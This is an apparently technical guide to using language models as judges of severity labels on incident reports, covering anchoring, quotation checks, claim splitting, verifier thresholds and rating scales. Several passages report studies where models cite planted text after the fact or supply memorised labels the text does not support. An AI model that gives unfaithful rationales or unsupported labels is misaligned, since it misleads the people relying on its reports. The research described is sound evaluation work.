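After reading Qwen's reasoning, the weak judge became much more lenient, while DeepSeek and Claude became stricter. Both caught more errors, but Claude also rejected nearly half of the right answers. Qwen's reasoning was full of hesitation and wrong turns, which may have given the strong judges grounds for doubt that a short, tidy rationale wouldn't have. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge approved more answers after reading the reasoning.

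Judges also react to how well the reasoning reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as one about the Earth's orbit. GPT-4o's approval rate dropped from 49% to 18%, although the answers hadn't changed. A clumsy rationale could presumably lead a judge to reject a well-supported severity score.

In text classification, whether a visible rationale makes the judge more lenient or stricter depends on the judge and on who wrote the rationale. Even a strong judge may be swayed.

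### Labels that name the author

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked in *Faithful or Fabricated?* whether judges follow a label and then invent reasons for doing so. Five small open-weight models each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries and could choose either summary or a tie. The labels named the supposed author of each summary, either an LLM or an older extraction method.

The judges compared pairs of summaries with no labels, with "true" labels, with flipped labels, or with placebo labels, which looked credible but carried no information. In a fifth condition, they gave a verdict under flipped labels and then saw the "true" ones. In most of the tests, one LLM had written both summaries, so even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

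When asked for a direct verdict without labels, the judges split their choices almost evenly. With "true" labels, three of the five judges chose the summary marked as the LLM's all 1,000 times, and the other two chose it 860 and 750 times. Placebo labels also shifted the choices substantially, though not always towards the same summary.

The evidence-first protocol, which the paper calls Proof-Before-Preference, splits the judgment into steps:

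1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quotes the passages behind each note, and gives no verdict.
2. The notes are locked, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

The researchers compared this with a direct verdict and with a prompt that only told the judge to consider the four criteria.

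| Protocol | Ties without labels | Ties with "true" labels | Verdicts changed after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0% | 0% | 76–85% |
| Criteria first | 71–84% | 8–22% | 76–82% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 83–93% | 5–22% |

Part of the protocol's stability comes from its judges nearly always answering "tie", which leaves few verdicts to change. That can't be the whole reason, because the criteria-first judges also called most pairs ties until they saw the labels. The pairs really were close to equal, so the experiment can't show whether evidence-first judges would be as stable when one option is clearly better.

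The evidence that judges rationalise is weaker. The researchers compared explanations written with and without labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same. By an automatic measure, Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label about 43% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's 25% to 35%, but the other three models' did so at most 10% of the time. The paper also reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By its formula, the paired explanations would be close to opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe of two comments on the same summaries.

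Other results are also inconsistent. The paper describes the direct verdicts under flipped labels as following the false label in one place and moving away from it in another. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called at least 97% of the pairs ties despite the labels. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs that could help resolve these inconsistencies.

This experiment is the furthest of these from text classification. A label that names an author is background information, whereas a severity score is the claim the judge has to check. The most direct lesson is to hide from the judge which model or person assigned the score.

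### Remedies and what they cost

The evidence is strongest for hiding the score, because Kapetanovic and colleagues compared judges that saw the score with judges that didn't, including on real classification data. Some of the hiding takes almost no work. For example, if the first model redoes the 280 scores that the judge rejected, the new records should go to the judge without the old score, the old verdict or an attempt number. The judge then can't check whether the first model fixed the original fault, but a person or a program can compare the two versions.

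Hiding the current score through blind relabelling has a bigger drawback, because it gives up the check on the cited evidence, as the previous section explained. A compromise is to give the judge the codebook and the quotations and ask it to list every score that the quotations fit. A program would then mark the first model's score as supported only if the list contains that score and no other. None of these studies tested this arrangement. Listing every fitting score is harder than accepting or rejecting one, so the judge may make more mistakes, and the choice of quotations can still hint at the first model's score.

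Telling the judge to ignore the score is a poor substitute for hiding it. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added such a warning, the planted labels no longer lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the messages that Llama had classified correctly. But on the one numerical task where they tried the warning, it did not reduce the drop in scores, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger.

The next remedy is to have the judge read the evidence before the rationale, most safely in separate calls, so that its verdict on the evidence is final before it sees the rationale. There is good evidence that rationales change verdicts, but less that changing the reading order prevents this. When Cai and colleagues told judges to work out their own answer first, the share of wrong answers they rejected rose only from 24% to 28%, compared with 40% when there was no explanation. This was a weak test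 because the prompt let the judge output only its final choice. The evidence-first protocol, which made judges write down their notes, appeared to work much better, subject to the reservations above.

Withholding the rationale requires a second call and loses any useful information the rationale contains. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurately three models judged answers to 40 maths problems. They were right 85% of the time when they read the justification and gave a direct verdict, and equally often when they saw only the answer but reasoned for themselves first. With both the justification and their own reasoning, they were right 91% of the time. The judge's own reasoning can therefore replace much of a rationale, at least in maths. For incident reports the loss may be smaller still, because the codebook and the quotations already contain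 what the judge needs to decide whether a score is supported.

The last option is to record a verdict before revealing the label. The judge first scores the text blind, the program saves that answer, and a second call shows the first model's label and asks for a review. This option has the least direct evidence, because the judges in Tapwal and colleagues' reveal test had already seen flipped labels when they gave their first verdict. The judge must also read the whole text twice, and a judge that gives a wrong answer first may repeat it in the review. People should check the cases where the two verdicts differ, preferably before they see the first model's label, since human raters who edit a model's label can be anchored too.

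A team can measure how much a visible score or rationale sways its judge by running the calibration set with and without it. The team should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because a shift in the judge's threshold can change both while leaving accuracy almost the same. The estimates apply only to the prompt version that produced them, so if the team later adds a rationale, it needs to measure both rates again.

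## Checking that the cited evidence supports the label

The specimen prompt asks the judge for one verdict on the whole record. An "unsupported" verdict may not show which part of the first model's reasoning failed, and a judge that also reads the rationale may be swayed by it. Both problems shrink when a team divides the check into smaller questions:

1. A program searches the source for each quotation.
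2. A model splits the rationale into single claims.
3. The judge decides whether the quotations support each claim fully, partly or not at all.
4. The judge decides whether the supported claims are enough for the label under the codebook.
5. A separate call reads the whole source and looks for passages that point to a different label.

In steps 3 and 4, the judge sees a list of claims instead of the rationale's prose. That presumably makes the judge harder to persuade, although the studies in the previous section didn't test this.

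Another invented incident report will go through all five steps. A driverless shuttle bus braked for a plastic bag and a passenger fell. The first model returned this record:

```
score:        4
rationale:    The shuttle braked for a harmless object. A passenger
              broke his hip and needed an operation, and the injury
              left him with a lasting disability.
quotation 1:  "The shuttle braked sharply for a plastic bag, and a
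              71-year-old passenger fell and broke his hip."
quotation 2:  "Surgeons warned him that he might never walk
              unaided again."
```

### Finding the quotation in the source

The search should tolerate harmless differences but not changes in meaning. Zhang and colleagues accepted a clinical quotation if it passed any of three tests:

- **Exact:** the quotation appears in the source character for character.
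- **Normalised:** it appears once the program has put both texts in lower case, unified the quotation marks and dashes, collapsed repeated spaces, and removed bullets, table markup and reference markers.
- **Elided:** it contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around the ellipsis appear in the source in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and needs at least two longer ones.

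Models do shorten quotations in this way. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) describes an interview quotation that looked altered because the model had cut some words and marked the cut with an ellipsis. But a cut can also change the meaning. "Surgeons warned him that he ... never walk unaided again" passes the elided test even though the cut removed the word "might". The program should therefore give the judge the full passage from the source.

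Looser matching is riskier because it can accept a misquotation that reverses the source's meaning. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are new, accepts a quotation when a word-matching score exceeds 0.6. By a common measure (twice the number of matching words, divided by the total words in both texts), "he did not walk again" and "he did walk again" score 0.89. More usefully, OpenNovelty automatically downgrades any finding that a paper isn't new if the quotation behind it fails the search. In the running example, a record with no genuine quotation can likewise count as unsupported without calling the judge.

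Searching the source text for a quotation can miss one that the model didn't invent. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) ran an exact search for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90% of them. Many of the others came from summary fields that the model had read but the program didn't search. For an incident report, the search should cover every article the first model received, including headlines and captions.

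One way to prevent invented quotations is to number the sentences in the source and have the first model cite the numbers, as *RIGOURATE* (2026) does for scientific papers. A program then copies the cited sentences from the source. However, a single sentence is often too short to serve as evidence. In quotation 2, for example, only the preceding sentence shows who "him" is.

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided long documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked four models to cite the chunks. Among statements that cited similar amounts of text, chunks of four to eight sentences gave the best citations in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the smallest available chunks never did. When Llama-70B cited four to seven sentences in total, its citation quality score was 0.51 with single-sentence chunks and 0.69 with four-sentence chunks. The first model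 should therefore cite short paragraphs where it can.

Both shuttle quotations match the source exactly, so the record moves on to the next step.

### Splitting the rationale and grading each claim

A model splits the shuttle rationale into three claims, and the judge compares each with the quotations.

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle braked for a harmless object | Full | Quotation 1 mentions the plastic bag |
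| The passenger broke his hip and needed an operation | Partial | Quotation 1 establishes the broken hip, but neither quotation mentions an operation |
| The broken hip left the passenger with a lasting disability | None | Quotation 2 describes a possible disability, not an actual one |

The support categories come from *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). A passage gives full support if it backs all the information in a statement, partial support if it backs some of it, and no support if it backs none. The paper's prompt suggests putting "according to the citation" before the statement and checking whether the result is accurate. "According to the article, the passenger has a lasting disability" fails this test.

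None of these categories clearly fits a passage that contradicts the claim. The guidelines for human raters describe an unsupportive passage as "completely irrelevant", but a contradicting passage is relevant. A team can add "contradicted" as a fourth category, or count contradictions as no support and record them in a separate field.

Partial support often means that a claim contains two facts. The second claim in the table would be clearer as two claims, one about the hip and one about the operation. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports problems with splitting claims too little and too much. One method that produced fewer than two subclaims on average tended to favour "supported", because evidence against a particular detail was less likely to be found. Splitting very finely seemed to add noise.

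Splitting can also remove context. A model can't check "It left him disabled" without knowing what "it" and "him" refer to, so every claim should name the person and the event. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) deals with lost context by scoring the evidence again against the full original claim. It tests whether the evidence justifies the claim rather than merely accompanying it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting helps only when each subclaim has its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. Otherwise, splitting can make the final verdict worse.

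### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The judge now compares the supported facts with the codebook. The quotations show a broken hip, which could be a 3, or a 4 if the disability lasts. They don't show a lasting disability, so the score of 4 is unsupported.

Two of the three claims have at least partial support, but the codebook makes the third decisive, so the judge shouldn't decide by counting supported claims. The missing operation doesn't matter, because a 4 doesn't require one. The judge should also consider the quotations together, since one may establish the injury and another its permanence.

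The first four steps can't reveal evidence that the first model left out, such as a last paragraph in the article that reads, "By March he was walking without a stick." A separate call should read the whole incident report and list any passages that suggest a higher or lower score. A keyword search can find candidates but can't replace this reading. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that scientific claims shared about as many words with passages that refuted them as with passages that supported them. A model trained to check citations did distinguish the two, giving refuting passages an average support probability of 0.50 and supporting passages 0.83.

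The finished check of the shuttle record looks like this:

```
quotations_found:   2 of 2
claims:             1 full, 1 partial, 1 none
enough_for_score:   no; a broken hip fits a 3 or a 4
contrary_passage:   "By March he was walking without a stick."
verdict:            unsupported
```

The contrary passage has its own field because "supported" refers only to the evidence the first model cited. If quotation 2 had reported a confirmed permanent disability, the 4 would count as supported, but the last paragraph would still be a reason to send the record to a person.

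With three claims per record and one call per claim, the procedure needs about 12,000 calls for 2,000 incident reports. Grading all of a record's claims in one call would cut that to about 8,000 but might reduce quality. Thakur and colleagues had the impression that their judge did better with one passage at a time than with several, but they didn't report a measurement.

### The TREC comparison of human and model judgments

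At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research groups test search systems on shared tasks. One 2024 task was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages and writes an answer that cites them. Thakur and colleagues assessed 45 sets of answers on up to 36 topics. Human raters and GPT-4o each judged whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it.

On 22 topics, the raters worked from scratch. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

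| | Human label from scratch | Human edit of GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label from human and GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's sensitivity | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's specificity | 73% | 79% |

The last three rows are calculated from the published counts and percentages. For sensitivity and specificity, only full support counts as "supported", as in the running example.

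GPT-4o worked the same way in both conditions, so a better judge can't explain the rise from 56% to 72%. The 14 topics may have been easier, or the visible labels may have anchored the raters. The pattern of disagreements suggests some anchoring. Pairs that GPT-4o labeled "partial" and the rater labeled "none" fell from 15.1% to about 8.5% of the total, while pairs that GPT-4o labeled "full" and the rater labeled "none" stayed at about 6%. The raters seem to have corrected obvious errors and accepted many borderline labels. We can't be sure, because no topic went through both conditions. Still, a team that builds its calibration set by editing the judge's verdicts will probably overestimate the judge's accuracy.

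When labelling from scratch, the raters were stricter than GPT-4o, choosing "none" for 35% of the pairs compared with GPT-4o's 18%. To find out which labels were right, the researchers sampled 537 disagreements from both conditions and had another person label them from scratch.

On the disagreements from the 22 from-scratch topics, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time, sided with the original rater 31%, and chose the remaining label 18%. If this person was always right, and every label that GPT-4o and the raters shared was also right, GPT-4o was correct on about 78% of the pairs and the original raters on about 70%. Those assumptions are generous, particularly since they rest on one extra person, but the estimates show that low agreement can reflect human mistakes as well as the judge's.

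GPT-4o and the human raters made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence. It also rated passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the sentence. A judge that does this would probably call the shuttle's disability claim partly supported. The human raters overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes appeared to rely on what they already knew. One rated a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported by a passage that didn't mention him.

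GPT-4o was better at comparing systems than at judging single citations. Its ranking of the 45 sets of answers correlated strongly with the human ranking (Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means identical order). A team could therefore use such a judge to choose between two first models, even if its verdicts on individual incident reports weren't reliable enough to use.

A narrower question may produce better agreement. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B only whether a cited document attested a statement. On 100 items, the judge's average kappa with human raters was 0.68, close to the 0.71 between the humans. The texts and raters also differed from TREC's, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap.

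### A judge more lenient than the experts

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model than GPT-4o, was also a lenient judge. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. Gemini judged whether the cited excerpts fully supported each claim. Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing then checked 80 of the claims, and could call a claim fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it.

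The judge and the researchers agreed 69% of the time on full support and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge passed a claim that the researchers had not.

These percentages imply about 25 disagreements. The judge was more lenient in about 21 of them and stricter in about four. Its share of fully supported claims was therefore about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. If the judge in the running example had the same bias, its 86% approval rate would correspond to a human rate of about 64%. The true gap could be quite different, since 80 claims is a small sample and checking a scientific claim is harder than checking whether someone broke a hip.

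Some of the disagreement arose because the researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations. In an earlier round, the experts had chosen their own claims, which often weren't the ones the judge had picked. A team should therefore settle the list of claims before it compares the judge with people.

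### Verifiers that set different thresholds

Goo and colleagues compared five verifiers, their term for judges of support, on the same cited scientific answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. The researchers also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages with human labels:

| Verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity |
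|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a literature-review system | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small model that tests whether one text implies another | 25% | 97% |

The differences between the verifiers come mostly from their thresholds. At the same specificity, AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well. However, they largely disagreed about which of 300 citations from the scientific answers to flag. Of the citations that one verifier flagged, another labelled 60% to 80% as supported.

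The rates in the table don't apply to the scientific answers. A verifier with 25% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag at least three quarters of any collection, yet DeBERTa flagged at most 18% of these citations. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the material, so a team can't assume that the rates from a published benchmark will hold for its own data.

Goo and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from human labels. The method needs a judge that returns a support score as well as a verdict:

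1. Take the *n* calibration items that humans call unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose α, the share of unsupported items that the team is willing to miss.
3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and use the *k*th score as the threshold.
4. Flag every new item that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 unsupported items and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. The rule then has at least a 90% chance of catching a new unsupported item, as long as such items resemble those in the calibration set.

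The researchers first used easy examples, in which the passage came from the right paper but didn't answer the question. A threshold that caught 90% of those caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported in a harder set. A calibration set for incident reports therefore needs near misses like the shuttle quotation, because random passages would be too easy to reject.

In *KREL* (2026), a verifier supplied quotations for all 286 medical codes that the system had assigned correctly. For 90.6% of these codes, at least one quotation contained the evidence that human annotators had marked. The wrong codes had no marked evidence to compare with, so these results don't show how convincing their quotations were.

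### Weak agreement with a legal expert

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked separately whether evidence supports a conclusion and whether it is sufficient. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two methods to extract the fragments of text behind its predictions. A legal expert also picked out the relevant passages. For ten cases, a second expert judged all three sets of passages, 30 documents in all, on both questions. Three open-weight models then answered the same questions.

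Llama-3.1-70B agreed most with the second expert, with a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support. The 95% interval around the 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be anywhere from barely above chance to fairly good. Mixtral and Gemma had kappas between −0.23 and 0.22. Showing the models examples of the expert's assessments raised Gemma's agreement with the expert but lowered Llama's.

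The extracted fragments were unusually poor, many of them scraps such as "agreement . 7 . on", and the judges were older models. Current judges reading whole sentences would probably do better. But deciding whether evidence is sufficient for a legal conclusion depends partly on professional judgment, and rating incident severity may too.

### A supported rationale may not explain the label

The legal study also shows that evidence can influence a classifier without convincing a person. Removing the fragments chosen by one method lowered the classifier's confidence much more than removing random fragments did. But the expert found the chosen fragments neither supportive nor sufficient in seven of the ten cases.

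A citation can also be correct without being faithful, meaning that it supports the answer but the answer didn't depend on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions (2024)* gives the example of a model that names the capital of Germany from memory and then cites a document that agrees.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether copying a few words of a model's answer into another passage could change which passage it cited. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions from five passages and cited one after each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and correctly cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the"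 to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a fourth set based on web pages. The added words caused the change, since the model would have repeated its original citation without them. Three search agents trained from the same model to give correct answers were no more faithful.

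Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading. The altered passage does contain words from the answer, so the model may have been following the instruction to use the passages. They didn't check the cases by hand to see which reading fits. Larger models may also behave differently.

A model's memory can also influence its labels. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about people who shared names with 995 public figures. Three models had to label each person's occupation, age and country from the text alone. When the text contradicted what the models had memorized about the public figure, none of them chose the memorized label. When the text gave no information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they couldn't determine the labels, but GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the public figure's occupation 17% of the time, though it never did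 so for invented names.

In total, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 such labels for occupation, age or country. Of these, 354 were true of the celebrity, and the text supported none of them. Warning that the project would remove inaccurate annotators raised the occupation figure by 8.7 points, and promising a bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4 points. Replacing the names with a placeholder eliminated the problem, as did a reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name.

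A support check would catch these labels because the texts contained no evidence, but it would miss a severity score that the first model based on training data about a famous accident and then justified with a suitable quotation from the incident report. A team can test for this by replacing the names of companies, products and people, running the first model again and checking whether the score changes.

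*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness (2026)* describes a more general test. Researchers add a detail to the input and record whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if and only if the detail changed the decision. For the shuttle report, the added detail could be that the operator had apologised. If the score drops from 4 to 3 and the rationale doesn't mention the apology, the rationale omits something that affected the score.

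Researchers disagree about how much such tests can establish. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit explanations that models write about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs, and reports that models' explanations do help. This finding is useful evidence about a model in general, but it can't show that a particular rationale produced a particular score.

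## Writing an integer scale whose points have fixed meanings

The check of the shuttle record sorted each claim into full, partial or no support. Many teams instead ask for a number, with a prompt such as "Rate from 1 to 10 how well the quotations support the score." A 7 from the judge may mean that most of the claims have support, that the decisive claim is probably true, or only that the record looks decent. The prompt doesn't define a 7, so every judge and every human rater has to decide what it means, and nobody can say whether a 7 counts as supported.

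A scale anchor is a written description of what one point on a scale means. For example, the codebook defines a 3 as an injury that needs medical treatment but leaves no lasting disability. (Anchoring, the pull of an earlier score on a later one, is different.) With scale anchors, the judge compares the evidence with the descriptions and gives the score whose description fits. Raters who disagree can then find the words they read differently. This applies to the first model's severity scale and to any scale the judge uses to grade support.

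### Yes or no, or several points

A five-point scale has four boundaries to define, compared with one for a yes-or-no verdict, and raters can disagree about each of them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the facts a chatbot stores about its user distort its later answers. A judge, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for two kinds of failure, and a human annotator scored a sample on the same scale. A score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

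| Agreement between judge and annotator | Irrelevant memories in the answer (52 answers) | Undue agreement with the user's beliefs (50 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 54% | 54% |
| Within one point | 88% | 84% |
| Same verdict, failure or not | 79% | 78% |

Raters agree more often when they have fewer options, so the rise from 54% to 79% doesn't prove that a yes-or-no question would produce better judgments. But a team that reported these exact scores would be reporting distinctions that a second rater often wouldn't make.

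A scale with more than two points is useful when the team would act differently on different scores. For example, a record whose quotation leaves out one fact probably needs a better quotation, while a record whose quotations have nothing to do with the harm may need a new label. The team can merge points later to get a yes-or-no total, as long as it chooses the cut-off before seeing the results.

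For a third question, whether the chatbot had used helpful memories, Pulipaka and colleagues chose only three points: failure, partial success and success. They had found in pilot annotation that finer distinctions were hard to validate.

### How many points

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of scales. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on all three, so the scales differed in range but did not limit how finely anyone could score.

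The researchers averaged the students' scores for each item, averaged the models' scores, and compared the two averages with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Ordinary correlation ignores a judge that is always one point too generous, whereas this version of the ICC penalises it. For two sets of scores on *n* items, the formula is:

```
ICC = (I - E) / (I + E + (2/n)(R - E))

I  variation between items
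R  variation between the two raters' overall levels
E  variation that neither of these explains
```

Suppose people give three texts a 1, a 2 and a 3, and the judge gives them a 2, a 3 and a 4. The correlation is 1, but the three quantities are I = 2, R = 1.5 and E = 0, so the ICC is only 0.67. The second measure was the average gap between the human and model scores, as a share of the scale's range.

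| ICC between people and models | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Over all items, agreement was closest on 0–5 and weakest on 0–10. The average gap followed the same order, at 11.1% of the range on 0–5, 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10. But 0–5 came first on only four of the six tasks, and 0–10 was the best scale for chatbot answers. Agreement depended far more on the task than on the scale.

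The 0–5 scale's lead over the 0–100 scale is too small to rely on. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale between 0.70 and 0.78.

The poor result for 0–10 is larger, but some of it may be specific to these twelve students. Agreement among the six men fell from an ICC of 0.90 on 0–5 to 0.84 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. The models' agreement with the men also dropped much more than their agreement with the women.

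The study also provides little evidence about scale anchors. The prompts for sentence similarity and toxicity gave only the two ends of the range, and the prompt for chatbot answers labelled bands with words such as "Average" and "Good". A ten-point scale with a careful description of each point might do better, if such descriptions can be written.

Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's scores across scales after converting them to the same range. For Mistral-7B, the intraclass correlation was 0.94 on sentence similarity but only 0.48 on chatbot answers. A team that changes scales midway therefore can't convert its old scores by multiplying, and it has to measure the judge's errors again on the new scale.

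Pulipaka and colleagues ran a smaller test before settling on five points. Three judge models scored 30 samples with rubrics of five to ten points.

| Points | All three judges gave the same score | Same band after grouping scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 70% |
| 6 | 35% | 55% |
| 7 | 33% | 67% |
| 8 | 10% | 47% |
| 9 | 7% | 43% |
| 10 | 13% | 63% |

The five-point rubric came first on both measures. But exact matches become rarer as a scale gains points, even if the judges don't get any worse. Grouping the scores removes some of that disadvantage and shrinks the gap between the five-point and ten-point rubrics to two samples out of 30. The test also measured only whether the judges agreed with one another, and three judges can agree perfectly while all being too lenient.

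The two experiments suggest that a team loses little by using a five-point scale instead of a ten-point one. They don't show that five is the right number, and neither included a scale with fewer than five points. A sensible limit is the number of points that the team can describe in words and would treat differently.

### Describing every point

Teams often describe only the two ends of a scale and leave the judge to work out the middle. Raters need the most help in the middle, and even a full set of descriptions can fail there. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to grade answers to questions about the works of five Chinese prose writers, on a scale from 0 to 3 with a description for every point. A human annotator independently scored 200 of the answers, and most disagreements with the judge were between a 1 and a 2.

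The wording partly explains this. An answer earned a 2 if it covered "most" of the required claims and a 1 if it covered "about half or fewer", so an answer covering three of five claims could get either score. Each score also reflected both coverage and irrelevant material, so a complete but padded answer and a concise one with a small omission could both earn a 2.

Wu and colleagues regard the boundary between 1 and 2 as inherently subjective, and the distinction between correct and incorrect answers as more robust, with 82% agreement. But they counted a 2 as correct and a 1 as incorrect, so every disagreement between a 1 and a 2 was also a disagreement about whether the answer was correct. A numerical boundary, such as "at least three quarters of the claims", would probably resolve many of these disagreements, and irrelevant material could be scored on a separate scale. If a team plans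 to turn its scale into a yes-or-no total, the wording at the cut-off needs the most care.

Describing each point on the scale doesn't make all judges equally strict. When GPT-4o-mini scored the same answers as the main judge, Qwen3.5-397B, their scores were within one point of each other 98.6% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini's were about 0.3 points higher on average.

None of these studies compared the same scale with and without descriptions, so the case for describing every point rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The evidence that examples affect scores is better. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began the research reported in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after adding a single example of a 4 to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant and seeing the scores of unrelated answers shift.

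In one set of experiments, five judges saw a reference answer with a score attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give the answers they were judging scores close to it. A reference answer marked 5 worked much better and brought the scores closest to human ones. A perfect answer gives the judge a standard to compare a chatbot's answers with, but no incident report is a perfect example of severity. For severity, it is probably safer to include an example for every point or none, and to check the effect on the calibration set.

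### Zero and borderline cases

If a support scale starts at 1, its lowest point often covers both "very little evidence" and "no evidence". Adding a 0 can separate them. It also makes averages easier to read, because on a scale from 1 to 4, a record with no evidence would still score 25% of the maximum.

But a score of 0 needs a narrow meaning. Wu and colleagues gave a 0 to answers that missed the core claims, contradicted them or were off the subject. The difference between these cases matters for evidence, because a quotation with nothing about injuries leaves the severity open, while one reporting that the worker recovered fully rules out a 4. It is better to keep 0 for the absence of relevant evidence and record contradictions separately. The program also shouldn't store an unreadable judgment as a 0.

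The codebook could include a "not stated" code for reports that never mention injuries, so that the first model doesn't have to give them a 1, at the low end of the severity scale.

Some cases will fall between two points however good the descriptions are. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* (2026) set a rule in advance for one common case. It scored 21 governance documents, including laws and company policies, from 0 to 3 on how well they covered 29 kinds of risk. Aspirational language in a preamble could score at most 1, because the author preferred to err toward undercounting coverage.

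A general rule, such as "when in doubt, choose the lower point", can cover cases that more specific rules don't settle. It makes the judge stricter, which should raise specificity and lower sensitivity, so it suits only teams that want that trade-off. Half points are a poor solution because nobody has defined what a 2.5 means. The human raters need the same rules as the judge, or differences in instructions will show up as judge errors on the calibration set.

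### Scores that bunch together

Judges often use only part of a scale. Li, Dou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the chatbot answers it scored, while GPT-4o favoured a 4 and Mistral Small chose 4 much more often than the human raters did. The AI Incident Tracker's developers also noticed that scores fell in a narrow band. If a judge on a ten-point scale rarely scores outside 7 to 9, the team is in effect using a three-point scale without descriptions.

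Bunched scores can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, the average gap between human and model scores on the 0–5 scale was 8.5% of the range for chatbot answers and 10.2% for sentence similarity. The models did better on chatbot answers by that measure, but their ICC there was only 0.52, compared with 0.91 for sentence similarity. When nearly all the scores are close together, even a judge that can't tell one item from another will be close to the right number.

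Some bunching is legitimate, since most severity scores should be the same if most of the 2,000 incidents caused minor injuries. The team should therefore compare the judge's scores with human scores for the same items, point by point. Telling the judge to use the whole scale could easily make its scores less accurate, because it might score similar incidents differently just to cover the range. If the judge puts too many items on one point, it is better to rewrite that point and its neighbours, or to split the point in two if it contains cases the team wants to separate.

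### The order of the points and the symbols for them

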